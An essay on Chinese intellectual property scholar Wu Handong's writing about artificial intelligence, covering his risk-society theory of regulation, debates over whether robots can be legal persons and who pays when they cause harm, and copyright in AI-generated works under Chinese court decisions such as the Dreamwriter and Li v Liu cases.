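# Wu Handong on institutions, liability and copyright for artificial intelligence in China

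## Wu Handong's 2017 account of AI's risks and the institutions to manage them

Wu Handong (吴汉东, born 1951) is a Chinese scholar of intellectual property and civil law who has written on artificial intelligence since 2017. The subject raises three questions for a lawyer like Wu: how a legal system should manage the technology's dangers, who should pay when a machine harms someone, and who, if anyone, should own what a machine produces.

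Wu comes from Hubei province, took his doctorate at Renmin University in Beijing and became president of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law in 2000, according to the biographical database China Vitae. He has spent much of his career close to the people who write China's laws. In May 2006 he lectured the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on intellectual property protection. He also led the writing of the experts' draft for the national intellectual property strategy and took part in revising the patent, trademark and copyright statutes. These details come from CNIPA's *Intellectual Property Dreamcatcher* (2014), an admiring profile on the website of the state intellectual property office. Its praise should be discounted, but the commissions it lists are specific. He was still active in April 2023, when a conference programme from his university's intellectual property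 research centre (2023) listed him as the centre's honorary director and chair of the university's academic committee.

### The plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, released *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), dated 8 July. The plan is mainly an industrial strategy meant to give China a first-mover advantage. But the State Council also called AI a disruptive technology that could change the structure of employment, unsettle law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. It asked lawyers to clarify the "legal subject" of AI, together with the related rights, duties and responsibilities. A legal subject is anyone or anything that the law treats as able to hold rights, owe duties and bear liability, such as a human being or a company. The Chinese phrase can mean deciding either which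 people and companies answer for AI or whether AI is itself a legal subject.

Many lawyers took up the task. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, a hostile review of the resulting scholarship, Liu Yanhong (2019) writes that AI research in criminal law exploded in 2017 and suggests that the plan may have triggered it.

Much of that writing relies on a distinction between weak AI, which serves as a human tool, and strong AI, which would have a will of its own. Liu Xianquan's *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, an article on criminal responsibility translated into Japanese, places them on a timeline, with ordinary robots in the past, weak AI in the present and strong AI in the future. Shi Guanbin's *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护*, an article on copyright in robots' creations, separates the two more sharply, arguing that legal discussion of AI presupposes the weak kind. Shi compares strong AI to the arrival of extraterrestrials and says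 that relations between two higher species would fall outside existing law. The distinction matters for any theory of risk because, if a danger always begins with a human decision, the law can hold someone responsible.

### Risk society

Wu had already developed such a theory five years before the plan. In *知识产权的制度风险与法律控制* ("Institutional risk and legal control in intellectual property"), Wu (2012) worked out how law should respond to technologies that endanger the society that makes them, using genetic engineering and the internet as examples. He does not mention artificial intelligence in the article, so it is evidence of how he thought about dangerous technology before 2017, not of what he concluded about AI that year.

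Wu starts from the idea of a "risk society", which the German sociologist Ulrich Beck introduced in 1986 and the British scholars Anthony Giddens and Scott Lash developed further. Wu summarises Beck as claiming that people now face threats to their survival which society itself has produced, and that the dominant economic, legal and political institutions help to produce and conceal those threats. Wu treats the risk society as a theoretical description of the present age, not as a historical period or a stage that some countries have reached.

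Wu says modern risk has three features. It is endogenous, because human decisions, laws and applied science now create more of the danger than nature does. It is global, because its effects cross borders. It is also plural, because its economic, political and cultural causes mix, so no single discipline covers all of it.

Wu uses the first feature to distinguish technological from institutional risk, and this distinction organises the rest of the article. Technological risk comes from the use of a technology. Institutional risk comes from the rules, and a law can cause it even while working as intended. Wu applies the distinction to his own field, intellectual property law, which he describes as a product of more than three centuries of legal development that may also be a source of danger. Developing countries adopted high standards of protection under outside pressure, without building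 up to them slowly as richer countries had, and in many cases people routinely ignored the resulting statutes.

Wu's clearest example of that failure is copyright on the internet. Any click by any user may infringe a copyright, but the law can hardly punish so many people. Infringement becomes normal, unwritten rules take over, and the formal rule survives in name only. Copyright owners can lock their works with technical protection measures, but if they all do so, the public may lose access to information it has a right to reach.

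Genetic technology illustrates the other half of the division. Wu lists damage to ecosystems, genetic discrimination, and possible harm to health from genetically modified food. Some of these dangers come from the limits of human knowledge, and others from people who foresee the bad consequences but go ahead anyway for political or economic gain. He complains that patent law readily grants rights over genetic inventions but cannot control the risks they carry. He thinks legal rules against abuse are necessary here but not sufficient.

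### Values, responsibility and control

His remedy has three parts, each of which joins two things that he thinks the law has let drift apart.

The first concerns what the law is for. Wu borrows Max Weber's distinction between value rationality, which concerns ends, and instrumental rationality, which calculates the means to them. On this view, intellectual property law goes wrong when lawmakers treat strong exclusive rights, which are a means, as the end. The ends he names are a balance of interests among those who create and use knowledge, a fairer settlement between developed and developing countries, and the public interest in the spread of knowledge. He names safety as the thing under threat in the titles of his discussions of genetic and network risk, but he does not rank it against the other ends. That omission would matter to a regulator, because a safety rule usually reduces someone's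 access or income, and Wu does not say here how much loss is acceptable.

The second part concerns who is responsible. Ordinarily, legal responsibility follows the breach of a right or duty. A state body finds the breach, identifies the responsible party and compels that party to remedy it. Wu wants to extend responsibility to more people. Creators would bear product liability for technologies whose development is forbidden, assessors would bear an expert's liability for their judgements about side effects, and policymakers would bear responsibility for the social risks of their decisions. This is meant to prevent what Beck called organised irresponsibility, in which many people contribute to a danger and none of them is held responsible. Wu includes the state in this, arguing that a decision is itself a risk and that whoever makes it is responsible.

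He also widens the range of conduct that can bring responsibility to include abusing a technology, misusing it, and choosing to use it out of self-interest. Only some of this conduct breaks the law. The rest is subject to moral sanction through public criticism.

The third part pairs legal control with what he calls 技术规制, the regulation of technology. The forms he lists are statutes, policy and ethical rules, not technical controls such as a safety switch built into a machine. For legal control, intellectual property law should exclude certain things from protection, forbid the abuse of rights and limit their exercise. Other statutes should restrict, prohibit or punish particular kinds of research, use and distribution.

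For Wu, the regulation of technology differs most from ordinary liability in its timing, because it should prevent harm from the research stage onwards instead of repairing it later. Moral, scientific-ethical and legal responsibility should apply from the laboratory through to the technology's use. Wu also proposes a principle of technological democracy, with a suitable degree of disclosure and public participation in decisions. He calls for both ethical rules and legislation, without specifying an order between them. In practice, China's AI rules moved from soft law, which guides without binding, to hard law, as the survey *China's Normative Systems for Responsible AI* shows.

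Putting prevention first makes sense because compensation requires a victim, a provable cause and a defendant who can pay, and all three are missing when a released organism drives a species to extinction. But prevention also requires the state to act before anyone knows how large the danger is. Wu describes this difficulty as a mismatch between the law's aim of certainty and the uncertainty of risk. He does not specify how much evidence a ministry should have before it steps in.

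Wu is more exact about ownership. He proposes a patent reward, in which the state pays the patent holder the invention's value to society, takes over the patent and puts the invention into the public domain. Wu thinks this suits medicines, as well as fields with so many patents that they block further invention. The proposal specifies who acts, on whom and when, though an invention's social value would be hard to estimate. He also proposes protection for traditional knowledge, a stronger public domain, and open access with free licensing. Existing law protects new creations but not the inherited knowledge they draw on, so some peoples lose rights they ought to have. Protecting traditional knowledge would fill that gap, while the public domain and open licensing would guard against private rights growing too wide. None of these proposals would stop someone from building a dangerous technology,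 a risk for which he offers only the general principles.

### A driverless car under these principles

Driverless cars were already part of the Chinese debate. Zhang and Li (2018), in *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控*, a survey of AI's safety risks and their legal control, listed them among the applications entering daily life. Wu wrote about genes and networks, so applying his 2012 scheme to a driverless car extends his argument, but it is a fair test of how far his principles determine the outcome.

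Suppose a company builds the car, a testing laboratory certifies it, a ministry allows it on public roads, and it then hits a pedestrian. With this scheme, we can readily identify the right parties. The ministry also cannot treat its permission as neutral, which is an improvement on a view limited to the driver and the manufacturer.

Read literally, Wu's account attaches product liability to technologies whose development is forbidden, so it does not reach the manufacturer of this car, which is lawful. Ordinary product liability, which makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect, might well cover the crash, but that rule comes from existing law, not from the theory of risk. Wu holds the laboratory responsible for its assessment without saying whether it must have been careless or only wrong. He also gives the ministry a responsibility, but does not specify a court, a way to measure loss,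 or a right for the pedestrian to claim.

The principles offer more guidance on what should happen before the crash. Regulators would examine the car during its development, publish some of what they learned and give the public a say in whether to allow it. A legislature could write these duties into law, but it would still have to choose the tests, the pass mark and the body with power to refuse approval.

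Zhang and Li go further. They treat AI as a tool, and therefore as an object of law, and sort its applications into those people may use freely, those the law should restrict and those it should ban. This resembles Wu's list of restrictions, prohibitions and punishments, but under their scheme a regulator could begin by placing each product in a class. It is still hard to decide which class a driverless car belongs in, and the classes alone do not settle that.

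Wu's principles offer less to a worker who loses a job to a machine than to the pedestrian. The employer has chosen a technology out of self-interest, which Wu lists among the kinds of conduct that can bring responsibility. But if the dismissal was lawful, the employer has breached no duty and faces only public criticism. The policymaker's responsibility for social risk might justify retraining or income support, but Wu's principles don't specify who should receive it or who should pay.

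## Whether a machine can be a legal person, and who pays when it causes harm

Wu's 2012 principles assume that a person or an organisation stands behind every dangerous technology. That assumption is harder to apply to a robot that learns and then acts without instructions, because nobody may have chosen the act that did the damage. In his 2017 article *人工智能时代的制度安排与法律规制* ("Institutional arrangements and legal regulation in the age of artificial intelligence"), Wu rejected, at least for the time being, the option of making the robot itself a legal subject that could owe compensation like a company.

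### Wu's argument

Feng Jie and Shi Guanbin disagree about robots but give compatible accounts of Wu's reasoning. Feng's *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019) cites Wu as an example of the view that robots are not legal subjects. Shi's *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019) summarises Wu to respond to him.

Wu compares robots with the two main kinds of legal subject, natural persons and legal persons. Robots are not natural persons because they are not alive. Wu also distinguishes them from companies, which are legal persons, because a company has an independent will and is made up of natural persons. Shi reports a further premise, that robots lack 心性 and 灵性 (roughly, a heart and a spirit) and so are not comparable to a group of people with human wisdom. Wu concludes that robots do not yet qualify as independent legal subjects and that treating them as fictional persons is open to question.

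That conclusion is milder than some in Shi's survey of the debate, which includes scholars who hold, on Kantian grounds, that AI must remain a tool whatever stage it reaches. Wu's "not yet" seems to leave room for stronger AI, but most of his premises don't. Better software would not make a robot alive or turn it into a collection of people. Only the premise about heart and spirit could change as the technology improves, so whatever Wu leaves open must depend on it.

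Shi attacks this premise by pointing out that the law treats people without capacity for civil acts, such as small children, as full legal subjects, although it is hard to show that they have intellect, heart or spirit. This is a good reply if heart and spirit are a test for everyone, but Wu can accept the example and keep his conclusion, because small children already qualify on his other ground, as living human beings. Shi also suggests requiring heart and spirit only of natural persons, and treating a program's output as an expression of will derived from the humans who made it. That removes the obstacle, but if the will is the humans' own, it is not obvious why they shouldn't answer for it.

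### Companies and chimpanzees

The comparison with companies matters most, because a company has no body or mind either, yet the law lets it own property and lose lawsuits. Feng Jie explains that when a company rents a shop, a human authorised by its charter signs the lease, so the law attributes the signature to the company. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord sues the company and collects from its assets, which are the collective property of its members. Every right and duty of the company therefore traces back to some human's conduct. A robot differs because no human acts on its behalf, and its acts are instead attributed to humans.

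This is a better argument than the claim that companies are collections of people. Under a rival theory from nineteenth-century Germany, a legal person is property set aside for a purpose and needs no members. Article 92 of China's Civil Code, the private-law statute in force since January 2021, comes close to this by giving legal personality to foundations built from donated property. A foundation has no members, so it is a counterexample to Wu's premise as his readers report it. But it still acts through human officers, so it doesn't refute Feng Jie's version.

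Feng Jie thinks robots resemble animals more than companies. In this view, a legal subject must meet a factual condition, the ability to understand rights and duties and act on them, and a normative one, a good reason for the law to grant it standing. Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors and learn from experience, but a chimpanzee beaten for taking another's banana learns only that taking bananas is unsafe, not that it shouldn't take them. Feng Jie says the same of robots, including those that use deep learning. The article classes these as strong AI, using the term more loosely than usual. Software that assists judges can match a case to earlier ones, but in Feng Jie's view it cannot understand why similar cases should be decided the same way.

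That example is out of date, because language models can now generate long explanations of why like cases should be decided alike. Feng Jie could reply that stating a reason is different from being bound by it. This may be right, but a court would then need a way to distinguish them.

The normative half of the argument has held up better. Feng Jie sees no point in making a robot apologise or go to prison, and a robot owns nothing with which to pay compensation. Making the robot liable might also help its owner avoid liability. Feng Jie imagines a pet whose legal personhood benefits only its owner. The owner sets aside a sum as the pet's "own" property, then tells the person it bit that compensation is limited to that sum.

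### The electronic person

Guo Shaofei (2018), in *"电子人"法律主体论*, took the opposite view and proposed a new kind of legal subject, the electronic person. Guo defined this as a machine or system built with electronic technology that has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. The definition excludes cash machines and automatic share-trading systems because they only follow preset steps. Guo did not want to wait for human-level AI, arguing that even weak AI already decides and acts with considerable autonomy and so is no longer just an object.

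If a care robot orders expensive goods on its own initiative, Guo would apply the rules for agents, whereas treating the robot as an object would leave the patient with the whole bill. When an electronic person causes harm, a human or company behind it would be liable only indirectly and to a reduced extent, which Guo expects to encourage the industry. But unless someone else pays the difference, the victim bears the rest of the loss.

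Guo also cites four precedents, which are weaker than they look:

- In November 2010 Paro, a Japanese robot shaped like a baby seal, received a household registration that named its inventor as its father.
- In February 2016 the US road safety regulator told Google that its self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law. Google had asked how vehicle safety standards applied to its cars, which is a different question from who compensates an injured person.
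- In February 2017 the European Parliament recommended exploring a status of electronic person for the most sophisticated robots, as one option among several.
- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to a robot called Sophia. Shi notes that its apparent intelligence later turned out to be the product of planning and publicity by its developers.

Guo concedes that such cases are few and that some are only proposals. None of them shows a robot paying anybody.

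Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, classes early AI as a tool but expects that robots with a fictional legal personality may appear in the era of strong AI. Sun's position is close to Wu's "not yet" because it requires autonomous consciousness and the ability to express intentions. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探*, a later defence of fictional personhood, proposes rules for creating and ending an artificial subject, appointing its supervisor, and handling its property and liability.

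### A robot waiter

If the robot is not a legal subject, the injured person needs a human or company to sue. Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, urged the drafters of the Civil Code to respond to AI, including in the rules on tort liability (the duty to compensate someone for harm, even without a contract). The final Code contains no liability rule specific to robots, so the ordinary articles apply.

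Suppose a restaurant buys a robot that carries dishes and adjusts its routes with experience. After six months, it has learned to cut a corner near the kitchen door. It then knocks down a customer, whose medical bills and lost wages come to 100,000 yuan. This example excludes any claim under the customer's contract with the restaurant.

The general rule, under article 1165, is fault liability. The customer must prove the harm, its cause, and the defendant's wrongdoing or carelessness. If waiters had reported two near misses and the manager kept the robot running, the restaurant probably owes the 100,000 yuan. If the robot had never cut the corner before, the manager had no warning and the claim may well fail. The customer could instead accuse the manufacturer of careless design or testing, but most of the evidence would be in the manufacturer's records.

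Under product liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness, but must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm. Article 1202 imposes this liability on producers, and article 1203 lets the victim claim from either the producer or the seller. The Product Quality Law defines a defect mainly as an unreasonable danger to people or property.

The customer can argue that the robot was defective from the day it was sold, because a machine that works among diners should not be able to teach itself a dangerous route. The manufacturer will reply that the robot was safe when it left the factory and learned the route in the restaurant. Under article 41 of the Product Quality Law, as amended in 2018, a producer is not liable if it proves that the defect did not exist when the product entered circulation. It is also not liable if it proves that the science and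 technology of the time could not have revealed the defect. So even a customer who proves an injury and a defect that was present at the sale could get nothing from the manufacturer.

Article 1206 softens this by requiring a producer or seller that discovers a defect after the sale to take remedial steps, such as stopping sales, warning users or recalling the product. If it fails to act in time or acts inadequately, it is liable for further harm. The customer therefore has a good claim if other restaurants had already reported the same behaviour to the manufacturer, but article 1206 doesn't help if this was the first accident of its kind.

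That leaves the restaurant as the business using the robot. Under article 1191, an employer is liable for harm its staff cause while doing their work, which is a form of vicarious liability. If a waiter carelessly sent the robot through a crowd, the restaurant would pay even if its managers had done everything right. But the article refers to staff, and a robot that is not a legal subject is hard to count as staff. Article 1198 requires those who run places open to the public to take care of people's safety there, so the customer could also argue that the restaurant should have kept the robot away from the tables, but that argument again depends on a failure by the restaurant.

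If the restaurant and the waiter were careful and the defect could not have been discovered, the customer may therefore bear the whole 100,000 yuan. If the restaurant's dog had knocked the customer down instead, article 1245 would make the restaurant, as the dog's keeper, liable without proof of carelessness. The restaurant could reduce or avoid liability by proving that the customer caused the harm deliberately or through gross negligence. Feng Jie's comparison with animals would seem to support the same rule for robots. But a court would struggle to adopt that rule on its own, because article 1166 allows liability without fault only where a statute provides for it.

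### Insurance, funds and the robot's own money

The American lawyer John Frank Weaver uses a similar gap to argue for personhood in *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, a 2019 Chinese translation from his book on robots and law. He would make the AI liable for its torts and pay victims from insurance or a reserve fund when the supervisor is not at fault, nobody else who dealt with the AI caused the harm, and the product has no defect.

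Shi works out such a scheme in more detail. Each robot would leave the factory with compulsory liability insurance, which would serve as its starting assets, much as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold and control the robot's earnings, but if the robot caused harm, they would be available to victims after the insurance had paid. The owner could insure the robot again after a payout. If insurers refused, the robot could no longer take part in civil transactions, and an owner who let it do so anyway would be jointly liable for all the consequences. In Shi's 2018 article, the insurance works alongside product liability.

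If the robot waiter has 60,000 yuan of insurance cover and has earned 15,000 yuan, the customer receives 75,000 yuan and is still 25,000 short. The first 60,000 comes from insurance, which a legislature could require without making the robot a person. Feng Jie makes this point by comparison with compulsory motor insurance. A compensation fund doesn't require robot personhood either, since the fund itself can be the legal person that pays. Personhood mainly adds a boundary between the robot's assets and its owner's. Here, that boundary gives the customer the robot's 15,000 yuan and protects everything else the owner has. Shi accepts that existing law is still adequate and that personhood is not urgent.

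Feng Jue, a different scholar from Feng Jie, criticizes this boundary directly in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, an article on the assets that should back claims from self-driving car accidents. Companies hold separate assets because this lets many investors pool capital quickly, and the benefit to society can outweigh the disadvantage to individual creditors. A separate fund for each car instead divides pooled money into small amounts. If 1,000 robots each have 20,000 yuan set aside, the total is 20 million yuan, but our customer can claim only 20,000 of it. The rest stays unused in the funds of robots that have hurt nobody. Insurance avoids most of this waste because it pools the premiums, so the objection is stronger against Weaver's reserve fund, if each robot has its own, than against Shi's insurance. The limit on what a victim can recover remains a problem for both.

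Some scholars suggest giving robots their own assets through a digital version of the Roman *peculium*, a fund with which a slave or a son could trade. The head of the household answered for the resulting debts only up to the fund's value. Feng Jue also rejects this argument, replying that slaves and sons were human beings with the reason needed to manage property, and that the law only recognised an ability they already had. A car has no such ability, and running each one as a separate trader would add costs that a single operator could avoid.

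Supporters of replacing liability altogether with a common fund point to vaccines in the United States. Lawsuits against vaccine makers disrupted production there until the government set up a compensation scheme, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease covered. Feng Jue thinks the comparison fails for self-driving cars. Adverse reactions to mature vaccines are rare and spread fairly evenly, so a fund can predict its costs. A software failure or cyberattack could disable many cars in one area at once, leaving a fund with too much money for years and then far too little. The vaccine scheme also relies on strict safety regulation to keep accidents rare.

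Feng Jue argues that manufacturers should remain liable with all their assets, because the threat of having to pay pushes them to make safer machines. They could still buy insurance or set up a joint fund, and a fund might replace liability to some extent once the technology matures. Critics in Shi's survey worry that the already heavy burden of product liability will discourage makers of self-driving cars from bringing the technology to market. Others want compulsory insurance combined with motor-vehicle and product liability, because product liability alone may leave victims uncompensated.

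The incentive argument looks weakest for undiscoverable defects, since a manufacturer can't fix a defect that no test can find. But which defects can be found depends partly on how much manufacturers spend on testing. Making them pay for harm from undiscoverable defects too would give them a reason to develop better tests, and customers would not have to pay for harm caused by what a robot learned.

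## Copyright and patents for what machines produce

In 2017 Wu held that a robot is not a legal subject, so it cannot own a copyright or owe compensation. On this view, either a person or company holds the rights to a machine-made poem or picture, or nobody does. Wu favoured protection. According to a later summary of the Chinese debate, he argued in 2018 that such output is a creative intellectual achievement of people and machines working together, and that it stays within a copyright law based on human personality.

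Chinese copyright law protects a "work", which means an original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science. To be original, a work must reflect its author's own choices. The regulations under the statute define creation as intellectual activity that directly produces a work. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, an article on copyright in AI output, cites Wu's 2021 textbook for the point that creation has two legally significant parts, conception and execution. Conception is the author's idea of the work to be made, and execution turns that idea into an expression that others can copy.

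This gives a usable but incomplete test. Since Wu rules out the robot as author, the author has to be a human who conceives the work, or a company that the statute treats as the author of what its staff create under its direction. But the test leaves open how much of the execution a human must do. That can decide whether someone who types a sentence and gets back a finished picture is its author, though it hardly matters for a novelist at a keyboard.

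Wu's later writing on AI output suggests the same view. The title of his 2020 article, *人工智能生成作品的著作权法之问* ("Copyright-law questions about works generated by AI"), contains the statutory word for a protected work, as does the abstract of an article he published in 2024. This word choice is weak evidence that his view is settled, but it doesn't suggest that he has reversed it.

Wu seems to have changed his view on a related question, whether developers may train AI on other people's works. Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察*, a Japanese-language study of Chinese law, cites the 2020 article for the idea of a statutory licence, under which developers need no permission but must pay. Li Yu objects that even a modest fee becomes very expensive when multiplied by the amount of data involved. Wu (2024), in *数据信息分析合理性认定的版权规则*, instead proposed a new category of fair use for data analysis,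 with conditions on the purpose, manner and consequences of the use. He kept part of the older idea by including "appropriate compensation", and also proposed database licensing, a way for owners to reserve their rights, and disclosure of training data.

### A law firm's report and a stock-market story

The first Chinese court dispute over AI and copyright began in September 2018, when the Feilin law firm in Beijing published a statistical report on film and entertainment litigation. The next day, someone posted the report without the firm's name on a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu. According to *国内人工智能著作权纠纷第一案*, a case note from Zhejiang Gongshang University, the firm demanded an apology and 10,000 yuan, and Baidu replied that statistical software had generated the text.

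The Beijing Internet Court held that a report generated automatically by software is not a work, even if it shows some originality, because only a natural person can create a work. The law firm in the case still won on the article it had published, because its lawyers had written the text themselves. The ruling is compatible with Wu's test, because someone who only types a search term into a database has conceived very little of the resulting report.

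A court in Shenzhen reached a different result in a case about Dreamwriter, the software that Tencent uses to generate about 300,000 news articles a year. On 20 August 2018, Dreamwriter generated a story on the Shanghai stock index in about two minutes. Another company, Yingxun, copied the story onto its website, including the notice that a Tencent robot had written it.

As Li Yu explains, the court first checked whether the story differed from existing works and was at least minimally original in its outward form. It then examined how the story was made. Tencent's team had chosen the types of data, the conditions that trigger an article, the templates and the stock of phrases. The court conceded that no human took part during the two minutes, but it refused to treat those two minutes as the whole creative process. The software was carrying out choices that people had made earlier, and the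 delay between those choices and the writing was just a feature of the tool.

In Wu's terms, the team conceived the article and the program executed it. Dai and Jin, in *The copyright protection of AI-generated works under Chinese law*, attribute this outcome partly to a special Chinese interpretation of "human participation". That interpretation is generous, since Dreamwriter produces 300,000 articles a year and a single set of templates could give Tencent copyright in a very large number of them. Wang Qian, a critic whom Li Yu cites, argued in 2017 that output of this kind results from applying algorithms, rules and templates, which leaves no room for creative choice. That objection applies more to a routine market report than to a picture someone has revised several times.

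### Which human owns it

The Shenzhen court held that the story was a work of the Tencent company that used Dreamwriter, and gave that company the copyright. The affiliate that developed the software received no copyright, although the story could not have been produced without the software. This follows the rule that the photographer, not the camera's manufacturer, owns the copyright in a photograph.

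Other scholars divide the rights differently. Shi would treat a robot's output as an indirect creation of the robot's owner, so that it can be protected without giving the robot any legal status. Cong and Li (2023), in *生成式AI的作品认定与版权归属*, want joint authorship to be used more widely and more weight given to rewarding investment. Xu Xiaoben, who works at Wu's research centre, comes closer than Wu to accepting AI personhood. Xu's *论人工智能生成内容的著作权法平等保护* (2024) proposes treating AI as a legal entity in form only, so that a court can consider human and machine as one source of originality. The copyright would then go to the human user.

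Li Yu goes furthest in the other direction, suggesting that whoever holds the training data could be an author once AI is strong enough. On this view, if a system read all 1,070 published chapters of the manga *One Piece* and generated the final chapter, that chapter would belong to the series' creator, Eiichiro Oda. Wu's 2024 proposal to compensate the owners of training data is much easier to administer, because most models learn from millions of sources rather than one.

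### Wu's test applied to Li v Liu

On 27 November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court decided Li Yunkai v Liu Yuanchun. Lin (2025) analyses the case in *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China*. Li had made a portrait of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Liu used the portrait without permission. Wu's textbook came out before such tools were widely available, so applying it to this case goes beyond what he wrote.

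The first test is conception. Li's prompts asked for such things as a Japanese idol and a cool pose, negative prompts ruled out paintings and cartoons, and Li set parameters that affected the layout. These instructions are more specific than the bare idea of a portrait, but they leave the exact face, folds and shadows open. They meet the test if a description in words can count as the conception of a picture.

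Execution is harder to attribute to Li, because Stable Diffusion drew every line and the court admitted that the prompts had not specified exactly how. Li's claim fails if a human must carry out the execution personally, but if the software is a tool, its drawing counts as Li's, as a camera's exposure counts as the photographer's. The court took the latter view and compared the case with smartphone photography. Wu's talk of people and machines working together suggests that he would accept it too, since the machine's share would otherwise disqualify the whole work.

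The software produced one image at a time, and Li revised the prompts three times before accepting the fourth image. Those revisions are the best evidence that the final portrait reflects what Li wanted and not just what the software happened to produce.

So Li is the author and, with no employer or contract to change this, the owner. The court reached the same result. But suppose Li had typed one short line and kept the first picture. By 2025, Chinese lawyers broadly agreed that simple, commonplace prompts do not produce a protected work, but they still disagreed about elaborate prompts. Wu's test has no obvious threshold for separating simple prompts from elaborate ones.

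### Whether prompts control the picture

Wen Tianji's *驳人工智能"创作工具说"* (2024) rejects the view that AI is a creative tool. Wen argues that neither the user nor the designer can predict the specific expression the system produces, so it is not a tool in the sense that copyright law requires. If a person later edits the output enough to make it a work, Wen argues, copyright should not cover what the AI contributed.

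Zhang Jinping explains why the comparison with cameras is weaker than it looks. In 1884 the US Supreme Court protected Napoleon Sarony's photograph of Oscar Wilde because Sarony had arranged the pose, clothes, drapery and light before the exposure. The camera then recorded that arrangement mechanically, so it didn't matter whether he controlled the chemistry. A prompt only describes a scene in words. The model determines most of the visual details, and the same prompt can produce quite different pictures.

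The US Copyright Office has relied on this difference. Jason Allen entered 624 prompts into the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, but the office refused to register it, and he sued.

Jiang Ge, in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性* (2024), answers that the randomness operates within limits the user sets, and that a large contribution from the machine does not make the human one too small. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that any randomness rules out authorship, since wildlife and street photographers also depend on luck. It is less convincing if the limits are very wide. A user who types only "cat" also sets a limit, but it would be odd to call that user the author of every detail of the resulting picture.

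Li Yang and Xing Hetong, in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性* (2024), defend the tool view by locating originality in the selection and arrangement of prompts. They would judge only the final expression and use the prompts as supporting evidence. But someone could arrange a prompt with great care and have almost none of that care show in the picture. Wan Yong and Li Yalan make this point in *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), where they deny that elaborate instructions necessarily establish originality. We can't tell from the number of Allen's prompts alone, 624, whether they patiently steered towards a planned image or were repeated attempts until a good one came up by chance.

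Copyright, then, seems to depend on whether the user's choices caused the features that make the picture original. Zhang Kaiye's *机器中的作者与创作* (2024) defines the author as the person who conceives a work and controls its execution. This is close to the formula in Wu's textbook but adds control. Depending on the case, the author may be the user, the system's designer or nobody. Zhang Jinping's version requires the user to have enough reasonable control that the user's original conception is an effective cause of the final expression. Zhang Jinping opposed protection in 2023 but changed position, partly because later court cases gave concrete examples of what users contribute.

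The control objection shows that Wu's view needs some requirement of control, but it does not defeat the view. Without such a requirement, "working together" could describe almost any use of a machine.

### Whether machine output needs an incentive

Other critics question the purpose of protection rather than authorship. In *我国著作权法之下的计算机生成之作品* (2020), He Huaiwen would accept a user as author where the choice of input closely caused the original elements. He Huaiwen regards all other output as a digital product that is not scarce and that computers can make and distribute cheaply. He Huaiwen also sees no evidence that suppliers need property rights to keep supplying it. Yu Wenwen's *再论人工智能生成内容在著作权法上的权益归属* (2022) would similarly put AI output in the public domain, since copyright exists to encourage human creators.

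Wan and Li add that copyright law only has to let the AI industry function normally, and that an extra reward would be hard to justify to other industries and would discourage people who create in the traditional way. Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, worries that protection would leave less room for knowledge to circulate freely. Cao would protect only compilations that a person makes by selecting and arranging AI output, and would let others use them under a statutory licence. In January 2025, according to the industry blog Creative First, the US Copyright Office similarly registered an image called *A Single Piece of American Cheese* because of how its maker had selected and arranged AI-generated material.

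Li Yang and Tu Teng, in *论人工智能生成内容的可版权性标准* (2024), reply that the effort worth rewarding is the repeated prompting, not the computation. They also don't expect a flood of rights, because each would be very narrow. Jiang points out that independently creating a similar picture is not infringement.

Li Yu argues that copyright in AI output would protect human authors. If machine output were free and human work were not, publishers would choose the machine output, and inferior work would displace better work. But copyright in an AI picture would hardly change that choice, because a publisher who does not want to pay for the picture can generate another for very little.

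Zhang Jinping points to the market forming around AI images. One example is *伴心*, a picture a Shanghai designer made with AI and image-editing software. Property developers took it without permission, and well-known companies invited the designer to work on advertisements, which shows that such images have commercial value. But the designer made the picture in February 2023, nine months before Li v Liu, so it is poor evidence that people need the promise of copyright to make such images.

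The critics have the stronger argument on incentives. Wu's 2018 case for protection rests on the human contribution to the output, not on incentives. But in 2012 he held that exclusive rights are only a means, and by that standard showing that a person contributed something is not enough. One would also want to know what the public gains from the exclusive right.

### What courts now want to see

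The courts have mostly followed Li v Liu, including those in Changshu and Wuhan. The Changshu court protected *伴心* as a work of fine art, and the designer's several rounds of editing made the human contribution relatively easy to see. Cao, who opposes copyright protection, wrote in 2026 that judicial practice tends towards it and that its supporters seem to be starting to prevail among scholars.

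By contrast, the claimant in a Zhangjiagang case over a picture of an artistic chair lost because there was no proof of the specific prompts or the process behind the picture. Zhang Jinping reports that the court still accepted in principle that AI output can have copyright. The claimant had posted approximate prompts online, and the defendant had consulted them, so the court went on to compare the two sides' prompts and then their pictures.

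That comparison creates a problem because, if copyright in a picture rests on its prompt, copying the prompt might look like infringement even when the resulting picture is different. Zhang Jinping rejects this conclusion because prompts and pictures are different kinds of expression with different audiences.

The chair case makes records of the creative process important. Li Yang and Xing treat prompts only as helpful evidence of originality, while Zhang Jinping would require a record of the creative process as evidence. Wan and Li give a theoretical reason for needing such records in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法* (2025), arguing that originality has to establish a relationship between a particular creator and a particular work, which a finished picture cannot do by itself. This seems right when a machine can produce a polished image from one word. Wu's test also needs the record, because there is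 no other evidence of the user's conception if they draw none of the image themselves.

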